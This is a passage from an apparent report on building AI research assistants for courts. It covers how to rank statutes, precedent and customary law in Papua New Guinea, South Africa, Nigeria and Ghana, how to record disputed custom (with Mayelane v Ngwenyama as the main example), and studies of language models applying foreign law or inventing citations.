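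Kenya also received general English statutes as well as common law, while Papua New Guinea's Act covers only common law and equity. An English statute that changed a common-law rule does not change it in Papua New Guinea unless the country adopted that statute. This matters to the widow because the English rule on long occupation rests largely on statutes that limit the time for recovering land. In Papua New Guinea she could not simply claim it as received common law, so her lawyer would have to find a local statute to the same effect.

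South Africa took much of its private law from the Netherlands. According to Maya, its Constitutional Court drew on Justinian's Digest, a sixth-century Roman compilation, and the writings of the Dutch jurist Voet when it decided a case in April 2025 about rights over another person's land. A developer who assumed that every former British colony uses English property law would give the assistant the wrong sources for South African cases.

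### A register of sources

The court can record its order of sources in a register, a table with an entry for every text in the collection. The entries below show what the register might contain for Papua New Guinea. The last two are invented.

| Field | Underlying Law Act | A National Court judgment of 2010 | A 1985 handbook of highland custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Statute | Precedent | Record of custom |
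| Issuing body | National Parliament | National Court | A university press |
| Date | Certified 18 August 2000 | Date of judgment | Describes practice in the early 1980s |
| Territory | Whole country | Whole country | One district |
| People it binds | Everyone | The parties; lower courts on points of law | Nobody directly; it describes one community's rules |
| Rank | Below the Constitution and Organic Laws | Binding on a District Court, not on another National Court judge | None of its own; the court may consult it |
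| Who decided the rank | Constitution, section 9 | Underlying Law Act, section 19 | Underlying Law Act, section 16 |

When the search retrieves a passage, the software attaches its register entry, so the model receives the text with its date and rank. The judge should see the same entry beside the footnote.

The last row guards against errors in secondary sources. The Federal Judicial Center, a research and education agency of the US courts, says that court decisions from before Papua New Guinea's independence have persuasive authority. Under section 21 of the Act, judges may consider these decisions, but the decisions have "no binding or persuasive effect". A clerk who has to cite the provision behind each rank would notice the difference.

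An assistant should check the dates of legal sources as carefully as their ranks, because a court normally applies the version of a statute in force when the events occurred. Kenya Law's copy of the Judicature Act is a good model because it lists 19 amendments and its identifier ends with the language and the version date, 11 December 2023. In 1977 the High Court quoted section 3(2) as a duty of "the High Court and all subordinate courts", but the current text also names four other courts. An assistant that copied the section from that judgment would give the judge out-of-date wording.

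Linna and Linna call it a "monumental undertaking" to write out all of a legal system's rules, and how they relate, for a computer. Building the register is a smaller job because it records only where each text stands, not what it means. In a collection like JudgeGPT's, lawyers could enter the statutes by hand. The opinions are far more numerous, so a program could label most of them using the court's name and the date, and clerks would check a sample.

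Some entries will still need a judge's decision. In Papua New Guinea, a person can join a community by adopting its way of life or by being accepted as a member, and can leave by joining another. The register can record which community's custom a text describes, but only the court can decide whether the widow belongs to that community.

### Searching in one order and ranking in another

An assistant should not base the order of its search on the order of authority. It can sensibly start with recent judgments, which rank below statutes but often identify the relevant section and explain how courts read it. It can then open the statute, check its date and look for custom and older cases. It should search every level before ranking what it found.

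An assistant that stops at its first good result will favor the source that is easiest to find, which will usually be common law because far more of it is in print. Under section 7 of Papua New Guinea's Act, a court moves past custom only if the parties intended custom not to apply, or if the matter is unknown to custom and the court cannot resolve it by analogy without injustice. Failing to find a relevant custom in a database does not establish either condition.

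Linna and Linna describe two improvements to retrieval. One indexes each provision by the dates on which it was in force. The other ranks results by authority, for example by placing Supreme Court decisions above those of trial courts, or by using PageRank, a formula that scores a document by how many others cite it and how often those are cited. Date indexing suits almost any court. Citation scores are riskier where judges have rarely applied custom, because the few decisions that did will have few citations and so score low. The rank in the register is safer because it comes from law rather than citation counts.

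### When the sources themselves are in dispute

In Papua New Guinea, the National Court's decisions of law bind all lower courts, but the National Court need not follow its own. Two of its judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about family land and leave a magistrate bound by both. Under section 20 of the Act, the magistrate then applies whichever decision appears most compatible with the Constitution's national goals and social obligations. Lawyers in other countries may argue for the earlier decision, the later one or the one from the larger bench. An assistant that showed only the newest case would hide the conflict and might present the wrong decision.

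The text of a statute can be uncertain too. One online scan of Papua New Guinea's Underlying Law Act has a blank where the Act's number should be, and its contents list gives section 3 as "Source ofUnd~rlying Law". Clerks can fix these errors in minutes from a cleaner copy, but Oxford Business Group's *Governments & Their Powers* called finding up-to-date copies of provincial and local laws "notoriously time-consuming and difficult".

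Even a perfect copy of the Act may leave the ranking in doubt. Section 4(3) lists five conditions for applying English common law, including consistency with written law and with custom, and joins them with "or". Read literally, the section would allow a common-law rule that suits the country's circumstances even if the rule contradicted a statute. Parliament presumably meant "and", which would fit the order in section 6, but the assistant should show the judge the actual wording rather than silently correct it.

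Two statutes can also conflict. Papua New Guinea's older *Customs Recognition Act (Chapter 19)* treats the content of custom as a question of fact and lets a court refuse custom that would cause injustice or harm the public interest. The 2000 Act treats the content of custom as a question of law and has no such general grounds for refusal. The difference matters because only decisions of law can become binding precedents under section 19.

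The 2000 Act has no clause repealing the older one, and QLS Proctor, the magazine of the Queensland Law Society, describes both as parts of one scheme with the Constitution. Two traditional maxims for resolving conflicts between laws give different results here. The first, that a later law prevails over an earlier one, favours the 2000 Act. The second, that a special law prevails over a general one, arguably favours the older Act, since it deals only with custom. Linna and Linna note that the first maxim holds only when the two laws have the same scope.

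Conflicts between translations are simpler to resolve when the law names the version that prevails. The South African Government offers the Constitution in all the country's official languages, and section 240 gives the English text priority if the versions differ. For a statute with no such clause, the assistant should show the judge both versions of the disputed phrase.

In all these disputes, the assistant should set out each competing source, the rule for choosing between them and the authority for that rule. If the rule is disputed, it should say so. If asked whether custom is fact or law in Papua New Guinea, it would quote both Acts, explain that neither maxim clearly settles the question, and list any decision it found that does.

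### The widow's case in Papua New Guinea

Suppose the husband's family comes from the highlands, but his father moved to the coast, where a local clan gave him the plot. The widow still lives on the plot. The brothers argue that under highland custom the land returns to the husband's male relatives. The judge first confirms that the court may hear the case, since special land courts deal with some disputes over customary land.

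The judge must next turn to written law and decide whether the invented succession act covers this plot. Custom is relevant even at this stage, because section 23 requires a court interpreting a statute to give effect to relevant customary practice among the people affected. If the judge finds that the act protects the widow's occupation, the act overrides inconsistent custom and she stays.

If the act does not apply, the judge looks for a rule that earlier courts have made part of the underlying law. The assistant finds none and reports the coverage figure for land decisions.

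The judge then turns to customary law, and the register shows that the brothers have relied on the wrong community's rules for the plot. Section 17 provides that the custom of the dead person's community governs succession, except for interests in land, which follow the custom of the place where the land is. Highland custom may decide who inherits the husband's savings and pigs, but coastal custom decides who gets the plot. An assistant can notice this by comparing the location of the land with the territory recorded for each custom. The parties and their witnesses still have to help the court establish what coastal custom is. The judge then tests that custom against written law, the national goals and basic rights.

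English common law applies only if custom does not, for one of the reasons in section 7. If common law has no suitable rule either, the judge makes one, taking into account the national goals, basic rights, analogies from local statute and custom, and relevant foreign law. The assistant in the original example started with the English rule, which comes near the end of this order.

A court below the National Court that decides a case this way must send a copy of its decision to the Chief Justice and the chairman of the Law Reform Commission. Either can refer the decision to the National Court for review within 40 days. Developers should ask both offices for these copies, which will include lower-court decisions on custom if courts have complied.

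### Why courts seldom applied custom

Papua New Guinea's lawyers and judges had instructions to use custom even before 2000. Ottley (2002), a law professor and former magistrate there, argued in *Reconciling Modernity and Tradition* that they looked for answers in English common law far more often than in custom because they had been trained in Anglo-Australian legal methods. Common law was also much easier to find.

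The Act has not ended the habit. Corrin (2021), in *Legal Scholarship and Pacific Islands' Jurisprudence*, wrote that many Pacific courts still tended to follow common law without checking whether it suited local circumstances or whether a relevant custom existed. Kiribati, Nauru, Palau, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu also rank custom above common law, so a clear ranking does not by itself change what judges do. Sir Salamo Injia, a former Chief Justice of Papua New Guinea, called the country's legal framework sound and comprehensive in remarks reported in The National's *Law incomplete, Sir Salamo tells forum*. He thought that developing the underlying law also took vision, passion and tenacity. Ottley and Corrin show a tendency to skip custom but do not count the judgments that did so.

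An assistant trained on these judgments is likely to default to common-law reasoning as well, and a search of them will return more examples of it than of other approaches. The published record makes this worse because the large online collections come from the National and Supreme Courts. Ottley describes village courts as the only courts that consistently apply custom, and the Federal Judicial Center says they serve about two-thirds of the population.

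Developers can counter this by making the assistant work through the statutory order for every question, whether or not the courts did so in the retrieved judgments. When it cites a judgment that applied common law, it should report whether the court considered custom and gave the reasons that section 4 requires. A judgment that skipped this step may still bind a lower court, and the judge has to decide whether the omission weakens it. The register must also record any higher court ruling on what the Act means, because lower courts follow that ruling even if the text seems to mean something else.

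### Whether a fixed ranking decides too much

A judge could fairly object that the register settles part of a case before the hearing. The parties often dispute the ranking itself, as the two Papua New Guinean Acts on custom show. If a vendor's staff enter one ranking, every judge who uses the assistant receives it, though no lawyer argued the point and no appeal court reviewed it. Linna and Linna describe the hierarchy of sources as generally accepted but sometimes flexible, and software tends to remove that flexibility.

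Without a register, however, the search formula and the model, rather than the judge, would still rank the sources, on grounds that the parties cannot see or challenge. It is better to keep the register but limit it to questions such as which court gave a judgment or which version of a statute was in force on a given day. The judge should decide whether custom is inconsistent with a statute, whether it offends basic rights, and which of two conflicting precedents to follow. Where no provision or decision fixes a rank, the entry should read "unsettled", as it would for custom against common law in Kenya until somebody finds a ruling.

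The judiciary should approve each entry in the register, since a vendor has no authority to rank a country's laws and a government ministry may be a party to the case. Publishing the register would let lawyers dispute an entry in open court, and clerks could then update the entry to match the ruling. Some judges may still accept a rank because it appears on an official screen. Linking each rank to the provision behind it would make checking easier but would not guarantee that judges do it.

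## Handling customary law that is unwritten or disputed

The judge in the widow's case has established that coastal custom decides who gets the plot, but no book or judgment records that custom, so an assistant cannot find it by searching. The assistant can still help by setting out what each witness has said about the custom, where their accounts conflict, and which questions nobody has asked yet.

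### How courts find out what a custom is

Courts usually learn a custom from people who live by it. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Proof of Customary Laws*, the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Britain's colonies, held in 1931 that a custom is valid because the community assents to it. Members of that community can best prove the assent, though courts also hear experts such as anthropologists. Some judges sit with assessors, lay people who know the local custom and advise them on it.

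A court can also decide what a custom is without witnesses. It may take judicial notice of the custom, which means accepting it without evidence because it is well established. It may also rely on an earlier judgment or consult a restatement, which is a written account of a community's rules compiled for courts.

All of these can mislead. Witnesses often have a stake in the case, as the widow's brothers-in-law do, and an expert's fieldwork may be decades old. An earlier judgment is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. In *Mabena v Letsoalo* (1998), a South African court accepted that a bridegroom had validly negotiated lobolo, the bride price, with his bride's mother, although the usual rule called for a male guardian. *Sailing Between Scylla and Charybdis* (Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen, 2014) relays the legal scholar T. W. Bennett's criticism that the court had "virtually no evidence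 of a rule of living law". The mother might have negotiated only because she was strong-willed or because the men were away at work. An assistant that cites such a judgment as evidence of the custom should also report how little testimony supported it.

### Custom as fact and custom as law

Legal systems disagree about whether custom is a fact for the parties to prove or law for the court to find. Nigeria treats it as fact. Under sections 16 to 19 of its *Evidence Act* (2011), whoever relies on a custom must prove that it exists, unless a superior court of record has already ruled on it. One such ruling is enough for later courts to take judicial notice of the custom. In a Nigerian version of the widow's case, the brothers would lose the point if they could not prove their custom.

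Shigaba notes in *Appraisal of the Scope of Application of Evidence Act* that the Act does not apply to civil cases in Nigeria's customary courts. Those courts can take judicial notice of customs under their own rules. *Judicial Notice of Customs by Customary Courts* criticises this practice as an affront to the right to a fair hearing, since a party has no chance to contest a custom that the court accepts without proof.

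Under section 55 of Ghana's Courts Act 1993, the existence and content of a customary rule are questions of law for the court. The judge hears the parties' submissions and considers reported cases, textbooks and other suitable sources. If doubt remains, the judge may adjourn and hold an inquiry, choosing the witnesses after consulting the parties. The court may also request a written opinion from a House of Chiefs, a traditional council or another body that knows the custom.

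A Ghanaian judge has a duty to search cases and textbooks for a custom, and an assistant can do that search. If the result is inconclusive, the judge has reason to hold an inquiry. A Nigerian judge who accepts an assistant's account of a custom has let in evidence that neither side offered, so the assistant should look for a superior court's ruling on the custom and, if it finds none, leave the proof to the parties.

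In South Africa, colonial courts treated African custom like foreign law and made parties prove it in each case, as Maya recounted. A 1988 statute let all courts take judicial notice of custom that is sufficiently certain and call for evidence on the rest.

### Custom that changes

In *Alexkor v Richtersveld Community*, a case about customary land rights, South Africa's Constitutional Court described indigenous law as "not a fixed body of formally classified and easily ascertainable rules" (quoted in Ozoemena, *Legislation as a Critical Tool in Addressing Social Change in South Africa*). The court applies living customary law, and two of its other cases show how hard that can be.

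In *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004), the court struck down male primogeniture, a rule that passed inheritance to the senior male relative, because it violated the right to equality. Deputy Chief Justice Langa wrote that accepting the idea of living customary law was less difficult than "determining its content" and testing it against the Bill of Rights. The majority feared that working out the living rule case by case would be slow and prolong uncertainty. Lewis points out in *Judicial "Translation" and Contextualisation of Values* that the majority replaced the custom with existing statutory rules.

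*Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2008) concerned a woman's succession as hosi, or chief, of a Tsonga-speaking community. Earlier chiefs had been men, but the community's traditional authorities had decided to install her, and the court upheld their right to change their own custom. An assistant that relied only on past successions would have identified the wrong successor, even with a complete and accurate record of them.

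Writing custom down can freeze it. *African customary law and constitutional rights in post-apartheid South Africa* (2013) explains that no code can fully capture custom, because once people depart from the written version, the law should too. The essay adds that the white officials who formalised custom under apartheid probably neither knew it well nor respected it much, and that Africans who dealt with them sought their own advantage. If a recorder interviews only chiefs and male elders, the written rule about widows will reflect only their view.

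An old version of a custom is also hard to displace. In a dispute over a Zulu chieftaincy, a full court (several High Court judges sitting together) held that one side had offered no evidence of "living" customs that differed from the ordinary Zulu ones, according to the Supreme Court of Appeal's judgment in *Themba Yende and Another v Felani Yende and Another* (2020). Anyone who argues that practice has changed may have to prove it, which will be difficult for people with little money.

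Some restatement projects try to reduce these risks by letting communities do the writing. In Namibia, traditional communities stated their own laws in a project with the University of Namibia, which published three volumes between 2010 and 2016. This approach gives a community control over the text's content and wording. It does not ensure that women or younger people have a say, and a judge may still read a text from 2010 as if it described current law.

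### Mayelane v Ngwenyama

*Mayelane v Ngwenyama*, which South Africa's Constitutional Court decided on 30 May 2013, is the best-documented example of a court working out a disputed custom. Modjadji Mayelane married Hlengani Moyana under Tsonga custom on 1 January 1984. Mphephu Ngwenyama claimed to have married him on 26 January 2008. Moyana died in February 2009, and each woman then tried to register her marriage and disputed the other's.

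South African law recognises polygamous customary marriages. A 1998 statute requires the bride and groom to be consenting adults and the marriage to be "negotiated and entered into or celebrated in accordance with customary law". The statute does not mention the consent of an existing wife. Ms Mayelane stated under oath that Tsonga custom required her consent and that her husband had neither asked nor told her. His brother supported her account.

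Two lower courts decided the case without examining the custom. Another section of the statute requires a husband who wants to marry another wife to get a court's approval for a contract dividing the family's property. Mr Moyana had not done so, and the High Court therefore held that his second marriage was void. The Supreme Court of Appeal held that his failure to do so affected only the property and that both marriages were valid.

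The Constitutional Court agreed with the appeal court about the contract but asked what Tsonga custom required. After the hearing it called for more evidence and received affidavits, which are written statements under oath. Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen summarise the accounts of nine witnesses.

| Witness | Standing | Account of the custom |
|---|---|---|
| Hosi Bungeni | Traditional leader in a polygamous marriage | A valid second marriage needs the first wife's consent, but the children's legitimacy and inheritance do not depend on it |
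| Mrs Rikhotso | In a polygamous marriage | The same |
| Mr Shirinda | In a polygamous marriage | Consent is necessary, but others will press the wife hard to give it |
| Mr Mayimele | Adviser to traditional leaders | The husband decides, and usually involves his wife only if her daughter's lobolo will pay for the new wife's |
| Dr Shilubane | Member of a commission on leadership disputes | The husband must tell her, but may go ahead over her objection if his family supports him |
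| Acting Headman Sithole | Traditional leader | She should agree; if she keeps refusing unreasonably, he may marry anyway or divorce her |
| Headman Maluleke | Traditional leader | Consent is unnecessary; he should tell her so that the new wife does not surprise her |
| Prof Boonzaaier | Anthropologist | Validity requires neither her consent nor telling her |
| Dr Mhlaba | Law academic | The families step in if she refuses; the effect on validity is uncertain |

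Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen count four witnesses for a consent requirement, four against and one uncertain. This count is open to argument because they put Sithole among those for the requirement, although he thought a husband could eventually marry without consent.

The witnesses were divided partly by role. All three people in polygamous marriages thought consent necessary, while most of the leaders and experts doubted it. Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen suggest that the court should have given the leaders and experts more weight because their work involves custom. This is a reasonable point, since an expert may know of hundreds of marriages, while a wife may know only her own. But leaders are not neutral about how much power husbands should have, and the summary identifies only one of the nine witnesses, Mrs Rikhotso, as a woman.

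### How the court resolved the conflict

Six of the ten judges joined the main judgment. They described the evidence as "not one of contradiction, but of nuance and accommodation" and combined it into a single account of the custom. A Tsonga man may marry again, though this is no longer the general practice. He must tell his first wife, who is expected to agree and help. If she refuses, others try to persuade her, then the two families step in, and the marriage may end in divorce. If he never tells her, the community does not recognise the second union, but its children remain legitimate.

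Because Mr Moyana had not told Ms Mayelane, his marriage to Ms Ngwenyama was invalid. The majority also held that the constitutional rights to dignity and equality require a first wife's consent, and it developed Tsonga custom to include that requirement "to the extent that it does not yet do so". Froneman, Khampepe and Skweyiya (2013) explain in *MM v MN and Another*, the law-report version of their judgment, that the new rule applies only to later marriages, because applying it to existing ones could be unfair to people who had married under the old rule.

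The other four judges reached the same result for different reasons. Justice Zondo considered Ms Mayelane's original evidence sufficient to prove that custom already required consent. Maithufi (2013), in *[2013] ZACC 14* notes that he relied on Ms Ngwenyama's failure to challenge that evidence. Justice Jafta, joined by two colleagues, also found that custom already required consent. He observed that the witnesses who denied this had not said they were describing the custom of Ms Mayelane's own community, and that rules can differ between communities within one people.

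Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen object that the evidence did not support the majority's finding, and that the court never asked when a social expectation becomes a legal rule. Telling a first wife about a later marriage might be like asking a father for his daughter's hand, a courtesy whose omission does not undo a marriage. They cite the test that a custom counts as law only if people commonly believe it is obligatory. The majority's finding has more support than their count of the witnesses suggests, though, because a witness who thinks a wife must consent also implies that she must know. Most of the nine witnesses expected a husband to tell his wife, but they disagreed about the deciding question of what followed if he did not.

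Others criticised the new consent rule. The traditional leader Patekile Holomisa, quoted in *Quote of the week*, wanted husbands to consult their wives but warned that giving wives a veto would force men to divorce and remarry. The same post points out that a later wife may believe in good faith that her marriage is valid and lose everything because someone else withheld consent. According to Lewis, the judges took their ideas of dignity and equality from constitutional case law without asking what the words meant among the Tsonga.

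### What an assistant could have given the court

An assistant could first have told the judges that written sources did not settle the question, as Ms Ngwenyama and the outside organisations that joined the case argued. It could then have set out the statute's wording and the two lower courts' conflicting readings of it.

Once the affidavits arrived, the assistant could have prepared a table like the one above, with each entry linked to the witness's own words. The most useful addition would have been a list of gaps in the evidence. In her *Founding Affidavit* (2012), Mayelane gave her home as a village in the Malamulele district of Limpopo province, so the assistant could have checked whether each witness claimed any knowledge of practice there. It could also have flagged words that needed explaining, such as a wife's "good reason" for refusing, which one witness mentioned but did not define.

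An assistant answering in one line might have written "Tsonga custom requires the first wife's consent", with real citations to Bungeni and Rikhotso, but it could equally have written the opposite and cited Boonzaaier and Maluleke. Either answer would have left out that the witnesses were evenly split, that telling a wife is different from asking her, and that practice may have varied between Tsonga communities.

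Short answers remain risky even after the judgment, because published accounts of it differ. Maithufi's case note opens by saying that lack of consent makes a later marriage invalid under Tsonga custom. For marriages before 30 May 2013, however, the majority found only a duty to tell the first wife. The South African Government's official summary, *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another (Women's Legal Centre Trust as Amicus Curiae)* (2013), distinguishes the two rules. A Mail & Guardian report at one point calls Ms Ngwenyama the first wife. Dafel (2013), in *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another (Women’s Legal Centre Trust as Amicus Curiae)*, attributes the High Court ruling to Justice Dlodlo, while Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen name Justice Bertelsmann.

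The Constitutional Court's decision and the High Court's 2010 decision are both reported as *MM v MN*. An assistant that matched cases by name alone could give a judge the High Court's reasoning, which both higher courts rejected. Assistants should identify each decision by court and date and take the holding from the judgment itself.

### Recording and reporting accounts of custom

For each statement of custom, the assistant should record the community, place and period it describes, who made it, how the speaker knows, and what interest the speaker has in the case. If any of these is missing, the entry should show a blank, because an unlabelled statement looks as though it applies to everyone at all times. In the widow's case, two entries might look like this.

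| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Elder of the clan that gave the plot, a man of 71 | Widow of 58 from the same clan |
| Place | The village where the plot lies | The next village along the coast |
| Period | "Since my father's time" | Her own case, in 2019 |
| Statement | A widow stays only while the clan agrees | A widow stays for life unless she remarries |
| What happens if someone breaks the rule | Nobody asked him | Elders made her brother-in-law give back the house |
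| Interest in the case | His clan might recover the plot | None known |

A language model asked to summarise these accounts will tend to blend them, perhaps into "widows may generally remain, subject to the clan's agreement", a rule neither witness described. The assistant should keep the accounts apart, show where they conflict and leave any reconciliation to the judge. The Constitutional Court did combine its nine accounts into one sequence, but its judges signed the result and published their reasons, so others could criticise it.

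The assistant also should not settle the matter by counting witnesses. In this example, counting would leave out the fact that the second account describes a time when somebody broke the rule and the elders enforced it. That is evidence that people treat the rule as binding. The assistant can point this out without deciding which witness is right.

The blanks and conflicts also show what to ask next. An assistant could draft questions like these for the judge to consider:

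- When did you last see this happen, and to whom?
- Has anyone refused to follow the rule, and what did people do about it?
- Would people regard what that person did as having no effect, or only as rude?
- Is the practice the same in the village where the land is?
- Does anyone in your community disagree with you, and could the court hear from them?
- Has the practice changed since you were young?

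Witnesses who give evidence by affidavit cannot answer follow-up questions immediately, which is one reason the evidence in Mayelane left so much unresolved. The judge should share questions for witnesses with both sides, since the wording of a question can suggest an answer.

If the assistant finds no account from the right community, it should report only that. It should never substitute the custom of a neighbouring group, even one with the same language. In a case decided by a South African High Court in 2022, a man argued that his marriage to the woman suing him was void because his first wife had never consented, but he offered no evidence that Pedi custom required her consent. An assistant could have wrongly taken that requirement from *Mayelane*, which was about Tsonga custom.

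Courts need a legal reason to extend a ruling from one group to another. GroundUp's *Court annuls man's second marriage because his first wife did not consent* (2025) reports a 2025 judgment in a case about Bapedi and Swati marriages. The judge relied on *Mayelane* and held that a contrary ruling from the Pretoria High Court was wrong because it had overlooked that case. The argument for extending *Mayelane* is that dignity and equality protect wives in every community. The *Mayelane* majority's finding about what Tsonga husbands had to do in 2008 is not evidence of Bapedi or Swati practice. Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen also find the Constitutional Court's order ambiguous about whether the consent rule binds other groups. An assistant should therefore show the judge both High Court rulings and present the consent rule as constitutional law, not as evidence of any group's custom.

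### Why knowing social norms is not enough

Language models already contain a good deal of knowledge about some African cultures. In *AfriNORM*, Gali, Belay and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 65 multiple-choice questions about Yoruba norms and taboos, including those on greetings, food, oaths and pregnancy. In one question, an elder enters and does not greet a seated young man. The correct answer is that the young man must greet the elder at once.

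Each question offers the Yoruba norm, a general common-sense answer, and a false answer designed to sound Yoruba. GPT-5 answered 64 of the 65 questions correctly in English (98.5%) and 58 in Yoruba (89.2%). In six of its seven Yoruba mistakes, it chose the false answer designed to sound Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell from 85.9% in English to 52.3% in Yoruba, where it chose that false answer 38.5% of the time. The test has only 65 questions on one culture, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages, and developers have since released stronger models. But the typical error was an invented norm that sounds local, which a judge from another region would struggle to spot.

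A model with a perfect score still could not serve as a witness to customary law. Local experts set one correct answer to each question in advance, whereas the witnesses in *Mayelane* disagreed about what the custom was. The questions also test what a person should do, but a court needs to know the legal consequences of not doing it. For example, a young man may be expected to greet an elder, but he does not lose his land if he fails to. A norm that is widely known among the Yoruba may also differ from the current practice of the community involved in a land dispute.

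The drop in performance in Yoruba matters for the more basic task of translating and summarising testimony. "She must know" and "she must agree" may differ by only a word or two, but the difference divided the judges in *Mayelane*. Courts should therefore keep the recording or the original text and have a competent interpreter check the assistant's version of any statement about custom.

### Whether to put custom in a searchable collection

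Putting accounts of custom in the collection would help offset the bias towards common law in searches. It could also reduce the need to prove a custom from scratch in every case, which costs money that a widow may not have and produces testimony that usually stays in a case file nobody reads again. Recordings would preserve what old people know, and a collection can hold rival accounts side by side, which a printed code rarely does. In Ghana, the written opinions that chiefs and councils give to courts would be a natural place to start.

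The risk of freezing custom is greater with an assistant than with a handbook, because the assistant can repeat one old statement to hundreds of judges. Each entry should therefore show when someone last confirmed it. After a period set by the court, the assistant should present the entry as history rather than current practice. An entry should never count as proof by itself. A judge can use it to decide whom to call and what to ask, and the parties must be able to see and challenge it.

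Consent is a harder problem, because a witness who describes family land to win one case has not agreed to let strangers search the account in later cases. Outsiders could use records of boundaries or sacred places to claim land, and companies could use them to train models. Under the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, Indigenous peoples should have authority to control data about them. Before recording anything, a court can apply this by agreeing with the community on who may search the material, for what purpose and for how long. Developers should keep such records in the searchable collection and out of the model's training data, because they can delete a document from a collection but cannot reliably remove it from a trained model.

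It is often unclear who can give consent for a community. If only the chiefs decide, they could approve an elder's account of widows' rights and block a widow's. A better rule would let the community's representatives decide whether to take part and who has access, but let any member add a dissenting account and only the person who gave an account withdraw it. Some chiefs will reject these terms, and the court should then leave their community's custom out of the collection of accounts and continue to hear witnesses.

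Judgments need separate treatment because courts normally publish them, and a community can't withdraw testimony quoted in a judgment the way it can withdraw a recording. Before writing, judges who hear evidence about sacred places or family secrets should therefore consider how much of it their published reasons need to include.

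## Keeping foreign rules out and labelling foreign cases

The assistant gets statutes, judgments and accounts of custom from the collection, where a court can date and rank them. But it can also use foreign rules that the model learned in training. In the widow's case, even with the right statute, a complete register and two careful accounts of coastal custom, the assistant could apply a foreign rule and conclude that she owns the plot because she has occupied it openly for twenty years.

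A foreign-rule error is an answer that states another country's rule as if it were local law. The Courts of New Zealand (2023) warned judges that a chatbot's information "may be based on overseas law that does not apply in New Zealand".

### How a foreign rule gets into an answer

Countries that share a language also share legal terms, but often attach different conditions to them. A question about "possession" or "succession" resembles English and American text as closely as it resembles local text. A shared term can also lead an assistant to add a requirement that local law does not have. *RCBSF* (2026) describes a contract-revision system that, given a contract under German law, suggested a clause confirming that the parties had exchanged "consideration", something of value that each side gives for the other's promise. English and American contracts generally need consideration, but German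 ones do not. The paper attributes the suggestion to the model's mostly American training data.

Copied statutes cause errors that are harder to notice. Suppose the widow's country copied an English act on land claims in 1960, including its section numbers, and amended the copy in 1995 to exclude family land. Most of the model's training data about that section would describe the English version, and only a few local documents would mention the exclusion. The assistant could then cite a real section of the local act but misstate its effect.

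Models have also seen far more text about some places than others. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) gave three models 100 everyday legal problems, set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked for a law that applied. Lawyers compared the models' summaries with the cited provisions and found errors in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

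The gap within Australia was even wider. Errors appeared in 39% of the answers that cited the national Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited a state law, the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales. Curran and colleagues suspect that the models had seen less text about state law, but they could not inspect the training data. The models date from late 2024. The lawyers' labels did not separate foreign rules from other mistakes, so the study shows where the models were weak but not how often they applied foreign rules.

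When local law has no rule on a point, a model may supply one anyway. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tested three freely available models on two data-protection laws, the European Union's GDPR and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Asked which article covered a subject, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. Other questions had no correct article. The instructions let the models say so, and they did for 89% of these questions about the GDPR but only 50% of those about the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic instead of English made no consistent difference, which suggests that the models were weak in Saudi law rather than in Arabic.

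### Labelled foreign cases and unlabelled foreign tests

A foreign case is easy to recognise when it is cited under its own name. In *Gilmai v Tol*, the National Court of Papua New Guinea listed seven cases it had cited. Four were local, one was an English decision on lawyers' discipline, and the other two were an American and an Australian decision about lawyers who had filed invented citations. The three foreign cases are cited in their own countries' styles, so a reader can see that they do not bind a court in Papua New Guinea. The four cases that ChatGPT had invented for the defendants' lawyer all looked local.

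A legal test stated without a citation carries no such label. The assistant in the widow's case might write that an occupier must show open and continuous possession without the owner's permission. That sentence names no country and would sound like local law almost anywhere. The judge could hear evidence on each condition and write a judgment that applies English law without mentioning England. If the judge sits in a higher court, lower courts may then have to follow the judgment, which would make the foreign rule local precedent without anyone having argued for it.

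The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance lists references to overseas cases as one sign of AI use. That sign doesn't help readers spot a foreign test that isn't labelled as foreign, or a foreign idea with a local citation. Some of Alrajeh's questions were about rights that exist in the GDPR but not in the Saudi law, such as the right to move personal data from one company to another. In the 15 cases Alrajeh checked, the models never gave the GDPR's article number, which would have given readers a clue to the foreign source. When the models invented an authority, they used an article number from the Saudi law.

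Even specialists find it hard to say which rule a passage relies on when it cites none. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested a system that looks for rules which French courts applied without citing them. Of its 66 false alarms, 37 came from passages that used a statute's language although the court had not applied it, and 28 identified the right area of law but the wrong rule. The human annotators had disagreed about 45 of the 66. A foreign rule might stand out more than these French rules did in French judgments, but a court should not count on a busy clerk to notice one.

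Banning foreign citations can therefore make the problem worse. An instruction like JudgeGPT's restricts citations but not rules, so a model that follows it will leave out the English case but may still use the English test.

### When nobody names the country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured which country's rules models supply when the user does not mention a country. They wrote 60 short questions phrased as topics, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and gave them in English and Chinese to seven models, four from American companies and three from Chinese companies. Each question ran once with no added instruction, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give only one answer, for a total of 2,520 answers. An annotator who could not see which model had written each answer recorded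 the country whose rules it described. A second person independently labelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

When instructed to give one answer, the models described US law in 74.5% of their English replies and Chinese law in 53.3% of their Chinese replies. The language of the question mattered more than the developer's home country. Under the same instruction, the Chinese companies' models described US law in 81% of their English replies. All seven models showed the same tendency under all three instructions.

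With no added instruction, the models were more careful. The American companies' models gave US law in 29% of English replies, and most of their other replies compared several countries or stayed general. Telling the models to answer "directly and concisely" did not make them more likely to settle on one country, but telling them to give only one answer made them much more likely to do so. A developer who adds a one-line "short answer" box to a judge's screen could unintentionally cause the same effect.

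Wang and Suresh suggest two causes: English training text comes disproportionately from the United States, and the people who rate answers during training may favour American assumptions. Their study was not designed to distinguish these from other explanations, such as hidden instructions that the companies add.

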